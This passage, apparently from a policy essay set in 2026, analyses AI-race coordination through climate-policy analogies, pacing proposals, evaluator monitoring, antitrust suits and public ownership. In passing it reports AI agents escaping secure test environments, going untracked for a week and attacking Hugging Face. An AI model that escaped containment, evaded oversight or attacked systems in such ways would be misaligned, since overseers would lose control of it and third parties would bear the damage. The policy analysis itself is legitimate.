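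Several cases fit their finding. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the first climate treaty. President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the European Union still started its carbon market in 2005. No other country left the Paris Agreement when President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* notes that Britain, the European Union, Denmark and China raised their goals despite the American defection.

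Aklin and Mildenberger think distributive conflict explains these choices better. Climate policy makes some people in a country richer and others poorer, and the result depends on which group has more power. Australia introduced a price on carbon in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, after a party that had campaigned against it won an election. The change of government explains the reversal better than anything other countries did in those two years.

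Their second argument is that much of the evidence for free riding would look the same if free riding didn't matter. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. Fear of free riders could explain the vote, but so could domestic interests. Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, represented West Virginia, a coal state, and had reason to oppose cuts in coal whatever China did. The same difficulty arises when American AI companies object to a slowdown because of China, since they could say this out of honest fear or as a convenient excuse.

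In *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply that the standard models imply neither prediction, so the tests cannot show whether free riding matters. In the example of the ten countries, each country cuts one unit without a treaty because that much is in its own interest, whatever the others do. A government can therefore act early, keep acting after a rival withdraws, and still be a free rider. If further cuts became less valuable as emissions fell, a country would even cut more when another cut less. The free-rider account predicts that countries will cut too little, which Aklin and Mildenberger's tests cannot detect.

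*The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* is the reply, and its title restates its main complaint. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but if the model allows governments to copy one another, ignore one another or do the opposite, as their defence implies, its supporters have to find some other behaviour that it rules out.

One such behaviour is cutting less than a country's own interest requires. Free riding explains why a country in the example cuts one unit instead of ten, but not why it would cut none. Many real governments seem to be in this second position. Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated in 2018 that each tonne of carbon dioxide would do about $48 of damage to the United States alone, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from $1 to $118. The country still has no national carbon price. Fuel subsidies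 are clearer evidence. The International Monetary Fund calculated that governments spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 on keeping the price of fossil fuels below the cost of supplying them. A selfish country would not pay its own people to burn extra fuel, and free riding by other countries gives it no reason to. The pressure for subsidies comes from voters who want cheap fuel and companies that sell it.

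Distributive conflict therefore explains why many governments haven't taken even the climate measures that would benefit their own countries. If they did, free riding would limit how much further they went. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that fossil fuel producers would bear most of the cost of change, so they pass the cost on to consumers or lobby against the change, and the result looks like countries defecting from a common effort.

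### Owners with something to lose

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe a conflict between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Climate policy destroys the value of the first group's assets and climate change destroys the value of the second group's, so each group may be fighting for its whole way of life. The paper calls this "existential politics", as distinct from ordinary disputes over who gets a little more or less.

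Their account also distinguishes free riders from obstructors. A free rider is glad when others cut their emissions, so free riding cannot explain why Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C warming target. Obstruction can, because the country's main export would lose its value if everyone else acted. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on lobbying over climate policy, according to a report that Colgan and colleagues cite. Such companies oppose even rules that would bind all their competitors.

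They compare fossil fuels with slavery, whose abolition also made a valuable kind of property worthless. Britain's Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, while in the United States the failure to reach a bargain led to civil war. They think climate negotiators have neglected the question of whom to compensate within each country. In *Existential Politics*, Green argues that governments have spent three decades measuring and trading emissions because they misdiagnosed the problem.

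The evidence for the other half of the theory is poor. If people defended assets threatened by climate change as hard as oil companies defend oil, coastal towns and insurers would be campaigning for deep emissions cuts, but van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) find that few have. Banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels, ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate action, and the most exposed coastal states in America keep voting for politicians who deny climate change. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been a lukewarm participant in climate politics, according to an essay for E-International Relations. People seem to organise much better against large, immediate and certain losses than against larger losses in the future.

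### What carries over to AI

The finding that governments carried on after others defected may not apply to AI developers. A country that cuts emissions alone still gets some cleaner air and a slightly cooler climate, and it doesn't quickly lose customers because a rival emits more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows alone loses ground to its rival every day. The Paris Agreement survived an American withdrawal, but an agreement to pace AI could end if a leading developer withdrew.

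Having fewer participants makes agreement easier for AI than for climate. Almost everyone on earth emits carbon dioxide, whereas a few companies train the most capable models, on chips that few factories can make. In this respect AI is more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply and resisted regulation for years. In 1986, when it expected American rules and saw a market for substitutes, it began to support international limits. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Nordhaus's club would. The agreement dealt with free riders, but it also helped that DuPont no longer expected to lose much. Open-weight models weaken the comparison, because anyone who downloads one becomes another participant.

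AI is harder to regulate by agreement than carbon emissions because it changes faster. A year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions adds about 0.02°C to global warming, so countries have time to notice if one cheats and to respond. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, did not come into force until 2005. Leading AI companies replace their best models several times a year, so an agreement that took that long would probably regulate systems that nobody used any more.

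Cheating on emissions is also hard to hide, because countries have to mine or buy the fuel. Even so, in 2015 China raised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years by as much as 17 per cent. A large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city, but outside observers cannot easily tell whether its machines are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Researchers may also need few machines to discover a better training method. Monitoring AI is more like monitoring whaling fleets than power stations, since official whaling figures became reliable only when observers went on board.

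Early movers have helped climate policy in a way that may be harder to repeat in AI. The political scientist Thomas Hale argues in *Catalytic Cooperation* that early movers can gradually change what is in everyone else's interest. Germany subsidised solar panels when they were expensive, Chinese factories learned to make them cheaply, and countries with no interest in the climate now install them to save money. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a safety method that makes models cheaper or more reliable, but slowing down would not by itself make it easier for its rivals to do the same.

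The danger to AI companies' owners seems to favour the coordination account of AI. The owner of an oil field can expect to die before the worst of the warming arrives, or to live somewhere cool, so most of the harm is an externality. In the worst case for AI, the owners die with everybody else. Colgan and colleagues' two groups would then be the same people, and they would have a strong reason to accept a law that bound all their rivals. But this depends on their believing in the danger, and homeowners in Florida show how long people can live with a threat to their own property without voting to reduce it. An AI company that fights a law covering every serious rival is an obstructor, and its owners either doubt the danger or expect to gain enough to accept it.

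Who would lose from a slowdown, and how much, depends on its length. If the world stopped using oil, an oil field would become permanently worthless, but a two-year pause in training more capable models would leave developers with their existing models and customers. Suppose a company has $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years. If they all stood idle during the pause, the company would lose about $4 billion of their value, or less if it used them to serve customers. That is an ordinary dispute about money, which governments could settle with compensation or later payment dates. The pause would threaten the survival of a company whose contracts fall due during it. A permanent ban on AGI would threaten the survival of any developer, which would have as much reason to fight the ban as an oil company has to fight the end of oil.

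## Agreements to slow down and the left's objections to them

The best-known early proposal for slowing the AI race was a six-month pause. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. The institute wanted all the main developers to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who had registered a new AI company thirteen days earlier. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so none of them had a new reason to expect the others to stop. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but no developer announced a pause.

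Nine days after the letter, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply from the left. The institute had cited their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in support of a pause. The paper describes language models as stringing words together without knowing what they mean. The four objected that the letter passed over existing harms, such as exploited workers and the taking of people's data, in favour of imagined ones. They wrote that the race was "a series of decisions driven by the profit motive", and that people could choose more than its speed. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems do.

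In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven American companies promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more joined later. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was about half the possible marks. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

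At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Most of the leading American companies published a policy of this kind, although xAI had only a draft when the deadline came in February 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later. Each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it, so they could all keep the promise and still race.

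### The employees' statement

The next attempt came from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories gave the coordination account as their reason, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

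The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which they thought the world lacked, but didn't yet ask anybody to do it. According to Fortune (2026), those means would have to include a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. A developer might privately want a joint slowdown but still race because it thinks its rivals don't want one. After July, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division could each see that the other two had signed.

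Whether a developer's signature is evidence that it will slow down depends on the game. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that plans to race gets 4 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races. It would therefore sign whether or not it intended to slow, and its rival should ignore the signature. In the assurance game, a developer that races gets 2 either way, so it gains nothing by misleading its rival, and its signature is some evidence that it would slow. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since even one that feared a reckless victory would gain customers if its rivals held back.

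### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow its gains in capability. One reason was that AI systems had been speeding up the building of their successors since about the summer, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's had been, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

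Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people much or act on their own for long, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would keep training models during that time.

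In the first step, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, whatever its rivals did. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify the other's compliance.

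The heads of rival companies agreed within hours. Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises their replies as described in a later lawsuit. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Two days later, Altman added that AI progress should be slower than it could be. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying* (2026), he described the aim as "walking a narrow middle path".

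In an assurance game, such statements help by making developers more confident that the others will slow, but with four companies their confidence has to rise a long way. Suppose a developer fears falling behind enough that it will slow only if it is at least two-thirds sure all three rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, it has to think each of them about 87 per cent likely to slow. Musk had called for a pause in 2023 while starting an AI company, so his rivals had reason to think him less likely to slow than that.

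### What evaluators could see

A developer can test a rival's released models by using them, but it can't see what the rival has built and not released. The embedded evaluators would close this gap.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to resume racing keeps two firms pacing, but only if each soon notices when the other cheats. With a hazard of 0.15 a year and the other numbers used before, joint pacing is worth 5 years of current profit to each firm. A firm that cheats runs at full speed until its rival finds out, and then both race. The last column below adds recursive self-improvement by assuming that the cheating firm's hidden models double its speed until the rival finds out.

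| Rival finds out after | Value of cheating at full speed | Value of cheating if hidden models double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 months | 4.15 | 4.68 |
| 6 months | 4.29 | 5.44 |
| 1 year | 4.57 | 7.20 |
| 2 years | 5.09 | 11.97 |

If hidden models double the speed of research, four and a half months of secrecy is enough to make cheating better than keeping to the agreed pace, instead of about 1.8 years. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a hidden model can speed up its maker's research, the sooner rivals need to know about it.

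An evaluator with a staff pass could also find out what a data centre is being used for, which satellites can't show. Amodei wants evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to examine how companies train models as well as the finished models, and to report incidents. This would also cover harm from models that companies are still testing, a danger that Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

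Evaluators can change what a rival does only if three conditions hold. First, they must see everything, which is difficult in a company that can lose track of its own agents for a week, as OpenAI did. Second, they must pass on what they find. A company will want to keep its methods from competitors, but evaluators could get round this by reporting only whether the company is within an agreed limit. Third, the company must be unable to remove an evaluator quietly, or the removal must count as a warning.

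Anthropic could take this step alone because letting in evaluators would barely slow its training. Its rivals would learn that it was still racing and would have no reason to stop. Evaluators can help with pacing only when there is a limit for them to check.

### The White House's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days, speaking to reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his position to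 the contest with China and considers significant legislation unlikely before a major incident because Congress is too divided to act.

Yet his government had already shown that it could stop a model. Fortune reported in July that officials had spent two months restricting frontier systems and releasing them selectively, and that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Anthropic's revenue still grew in the third quarter, which suggests that a frontier developer can survive a compulsory delay that doesn't apply to its rivals. The evidence is limited, because the suspension was short and the company could keep selling older models.

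On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes them as "morally binding" and says the signatories left open the possibility of putting them into law.

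Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented the Accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord may still remove a small multipolar trap over the cost of precautions, because if all six companies hire auditors, none falls behind the others by doing so. But the companies did not agree to limit their speed, so each still faces the same choice between racing and pacing. One signatory, Nvidia, sells the chips that the others race with and would lose sales if they slowed down.

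On 3 December, the White House gave the six companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei's third step began before his second. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in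 any military decision made with AI, but neither government put this in writing after the talks.

A channel for reporting incidents would be useful if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers, because a government that heard nothing might think the attack was deliberate. But the channel carries only what each side chooses to report, so neither can use it to learn what the other has built. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also very hard to check from outside. The superpowers' agreements lasted best when each side could see whether the other was keeping them, and neither the channel nor the promise allows that.

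Without a binding agreement with China, American companies are limited in how far they can slow down. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American models. If the American leaders halved their pace while Chinese developers matched the leaders' former pace, the gap would close in about six months, or later if the Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models. Amodei wants a year or two. He argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter chip controls to protect it.

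### Five principles for a law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned his plan into an outline for American legislation. Its five principles are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

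Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. Both are awkward requests for an AI company, since one national rule would be simpler for the industry and protection against lawsuits would benefit it.

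A law can penalize developers that don't slow down, which evaluators and public statements can't do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty worth more than 1 would make slowing the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. Liability alone is weaker, as Amodei agrees, because a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is worth. But an American penalty applies only to companies within reach of American courts.

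Legislators would also have to decide what to measure. A cap on computing power would leave developers free to look for better training methods, which their AI systems are getting good at finding. A cap on how much research AI may do would target the danger more directly, but inspectors would need to agree on where a researcher's work ends and an AI agent's begins. Capping the wrong quantity can fail, as it did when the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries put more warheads on each missile.

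### A slowdown or a cartel

Some on the left think the plan would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead, a possibility raised in NPR's reporting. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, written for the Washington Monthly. Both work at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. They still propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

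Firms can profit by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Suppose two developers each earn 100 a year and spend 60 of it on the next model, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to halve that spending, each keeps another 30, and customers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. The developers would benefit from this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe.

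American law is hostile to such agreements for this reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's biggest carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the justices held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down without a law permitting it would have to get around that ruling.

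Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks are now evidence in a lawsuit.

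Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California on 18 September, and they hope to represent all paying subscribers. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. Prices go up in most cartel cases, but the plaintiffs say that here the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition.

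According to Levine, the four subscribers suing allege that the companies also negotiated in private, through a working group that had met regularly since July. No court has tested these allegations. As of 3 October, the companies had not answered the complaint, and the judge had not decided whether the four could represent other subscribers. The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

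The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs object to companies making decisions about AI safety among themselves, which is close to Hanley and Rao's complaint. They have no objection to companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

There are good replies to the charge that the plan protects incumbents. A limit on the most capable models binds the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Musk's company was behind, and he agreed as readily as Altman did. Critics can say that leaders want to keep their lead and laggards want to close the gap, but then self-interest would explain support from anyone in the race. Long computing contracts like Anthropic's also reduce how much money companies would save by slowing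 down.

The objection is stronger for fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than a thousandth of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay half. A law could reduce this burden on start-ups by applying only to models above some level of capability. If the leading companies negotiated a private agreement among themselves, no start-up would be there to ask for such a threshold.

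### Who checks the companies

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the share sale. Lina Khan, who headed the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also rejects self-policing.

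Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf replies that bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish a bank, whereas METR can't punish Anthropic. Even supervisors with legal powers can miss problems. In 2012 about a hundred examiners from two American regulators were working inside JPMorgan Chase when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion.

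Fudenberg and Koh's model gives part of an answer. Firms that would both rather pace than race can punish a cheat themselves by racing again. They only need to know what the other is doing, and an evaluator without any powers can tell them. But the firms will only police the risks that worry them. If both prefer a level of danger that the public would not accept, the evaluator's reports won't change what either firm does. Karpf is therefore right about the externality, but Amodei's evaluators could help with the coordination failure.

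By November Amodei had moved somewhat closer to his critics, since his second essay is mostly about legislation. He also defends Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers far too low.

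### American power

Amodei says openly that pacing should preserve the American lead. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, disagree on much else, but both object that his plan serves American power. The order of its steps gives their objection some support, because the democracies would first agree among themselves while keeping advanced chips from China, and then ask China to join.

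A Chinese government that accepted such an offer might be agreeing to stay behind. In the assurance game, a country that slows down when its rival does gets 3, better than the 2 it would get from racing. But if slowing down meant permanent second place, worth perhaps 1.5, racing would be better whatever the Americans did, and trust and inspections wouldn't make slowing down the better choice.

Unequal agreements can last for a while. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of roughly 5 to 5 to 3. The treaty stopped a very expensive race for more than a decade, but Japan's navy resented its smaller share, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave. American concessions in the agreement included a promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. The United States could similarly offer China chips in exchange for inspections. Amodei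 wants to keep export controls, which would rule this out, and he would presumably answer that China could use the chips to cheat.

The Toda Peace Institute, a peacebuilding research organisation, had made a broader objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. It argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, a coalition of democracies can't govern them alone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, and wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting testing standards. These countries have no laboratories to slow down, so they aren't players in the developers' game, and nobody in Amodei's second step would represent them. But a process open to all of them would be slow, as the Kyoto Protocol was.

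### The profit incentive

None of Amodei's three steps changes what developers owe or what their investors expect. He promises that pacing would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic of capital would take as an admission that the profit motive matters. In 2023, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors made the same complaint about the pause letter, saying it treated the race as a question of speed and left out the profit motive.

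An agreement can work without removing the motive for breaking it. Mill owners still sought profit after the Factory Acts, and DuPont still made money after the Montreal Protocol. In both cases the law barred every firm it covered from one way of making a profit. If the law limited the pace of AI development, companies could still compete on price, reliability and convenience.

The left's objection is better as a prediction about what happens next. Owners spent years trying to weaken the Factory Acts after Parliament passed them, and AI companies will have stronger reasons to try to weaken an agreement as their payments for computing come due. Amodei's steps include no way to postpone those payments. Those who want to go further, such as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in their bill, start from the companies' power rather than their distrust of each other.

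### Why the rivals agreed, and whether anyone has slowed

The leaders of four competing companies publicly agreed within a day that AI should advance more slowly, as one would expect if they knew that competition kept each of them from slowing down alone. More than a thousand of their employees had already given the same explanation, and Altman accepted the first step although it would let outsiders see OpenAI's failures. Executives who only wanted to reassure the public could have chosen a safer subject than the chance of losing control of their products.

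But the plan also suited them. The leaders would keep their lead over China, and a government that had just suspended Anthropic's models might be easier to deal with if the industry wrote the first draft of the rules. Above all, agreeing required very little of them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, which doesn't slow a company down. No developer has publicly committed to a particular rate of progress, even on condition that the others do the same. In an assurance game, such a conditional promise would have carried almost no risk, since nobody would have to keep it unless everyone did.

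Both explanations are probably partly right. The executives seem to want a slower race, as the coordination account says, but so far they have offered only measures that leave their own position in it untouched, as the left would expect. A bill that bound all of them would be a fairer test, but they haven't had to face it because the president is opposed.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. In both cases OpenAI was reacting to faults in its own models, and it might have done the same without any talk of pacing. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new leading models in November, and Anthropic's came only about ten weeks after its previous one.

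Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have gone without the September statements, so the companies may have slowed a little. Amodei didn't claim that they had, and wrote in his November essay that "now everything is happening faster". The subscribers suing over the slowdown concede in their complaint that it hasn't yet affected any model they pay for.

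## Public ownership, bans and other remedies aimed at capital

Audits, embedded evaluators and agreements on pacing would leave the AI companies with the same owners, who would expect the same returns. Critics of capital mostly want to change who owns the companies, or to stop them by law regardless of ownership. Some of their proposals would slow the race considerably, and one or two might speed it up.

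### Half of every company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a public fund would hold the shares, worth about $7 trillion at current prices, and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down".

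The fund would also gain about as much whichever company won the race, because it would own half of each, whereas someone who owns part of only one company loses when a rival wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents this as lower enmity between teams. If private owners lose everything when a rival wins, which is an enmity of 1, and managers give equal weight to private owners and the fund, enmity falls to 0.5. For five teams that know one another's capability, the chance of disaster then falls from 83 to 67 per cent. If managers considered only the private owners, it would stay at 83 per cent.

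A public owner would also bear more of the harm. Suppose a delay for safety cut the fund's payments by a tenth, or about $100 a person. American regulators typically value a prevented death at more than $10 million. By that standard, people should accept the loss if the delay lowered each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. For a company's shareholders, who can't lose more than the company is worth, the delay would be worthwhile only if it averted a far larger danger.

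Voters might not reason this way once the payments arrived. Sanders's office cites the public funds of Norway and Alaska, but those invest oil money in other companies around the world, so their income no longer depends on pumping more oil. The AI fund would own shares in the AI companies themselves, so, like the OpenAI Foundation, it would lose money whenever it slowed them down.

The commission might not want to slow the AI companies down. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and President Trump, who has suggested federal stakes in AI companies, wants to win the race. Owning half of a company's stock may also not bring half the votes. Anthropic's founders and a separate trust choose its directors, for example, so the law would have to override such arrangements.

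### A single national project

If the US government merged the leading American developers into one, fewer teams would be racing. Suppose there are four American teams and one Chinese team, and the merger leaves one in each country. With enmity at 0.5 and every team's capability known to all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at 67 per cent before the merger and 42 per cent after it. But the remaining rivalry would be between two governments, and each might think the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity would then be 1, and the chance of disaster after the merger would be 67 per cent, the same as before it.

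The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1947 this civilian agency owned the plants that made material for nuclear weapons. It had no shareholders and no domestic competitors, but the US stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950. In 1952 the commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition. It also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split the agency in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted.

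A single project would concentrate power as well. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk control of AGI because they feared a dictatorship, and a president in charge of the only American project would have more power than Musk could have had. Researchers who disagreed with the project's leaders would have no rival laboratory to join. If the work were secret, they might not be able to explain why they left.

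A single global public project would, in theory, remove the rivalry between states. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. China could raise the same objection to any scheme that the leading country designed.

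### Purpose trusts

The economist Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), agrees that ownership has to change but doubts that the state should be the new owner. He wants to share the wealth from AI, weaken the profit motive and bring regulation inside the companies, because he thinks outside regulators will never catch up with the technology.

Dorman grants that a government with a large stake could demand that companies publish everything relevant to regulation in real time. This would also help with the race, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm gains less by breaking an agreement when its rival notices sooner. But Dorman points out that people vote only every few years, and that their mandate is weak by the time it reaches the officials who make decisions. People also disagree about what AI should do, and a state may want to use it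 for surveillance that many of them fear.

He therefore proposes purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. Several trusts, each with its own priorities, could own AI developers at the same time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is already a purpose trust under Delaware law, but the company's profits still belong to ordinary investors. Dorman's trusts would replace the investors, so they would be a much better test of whether investors' demand for returns drives the race.

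Without investors, AI developers would still fear that somebody worse will build powerful AI first. OpenAI was a nonprofit when its charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge. Trusts with different purposes might distrust one another just as much, and having more owners could add competitors to the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Five trusts in that position would take every precaution only if each regarded a rival's success as at least 80 per cent as good as its own (an enmity of 0.2 or less).

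The trusts would also have to pay for computers. If they borrowed the money, they would owe fixed payments, as Anthropic does, and could come under the same pressure to grow. A public grant would avoid this, but whoever made the grant could decide how fast the trusts grow.

### Breaking up the companies

A government can break up an AI company by separating its AI work from its other businesses, or by splitting one developer into several. Sanders's fund bill would require companies to separate their AI work so that the public could take half of the AI business alone. Google, for example, would have to split off its AI from its search engine.

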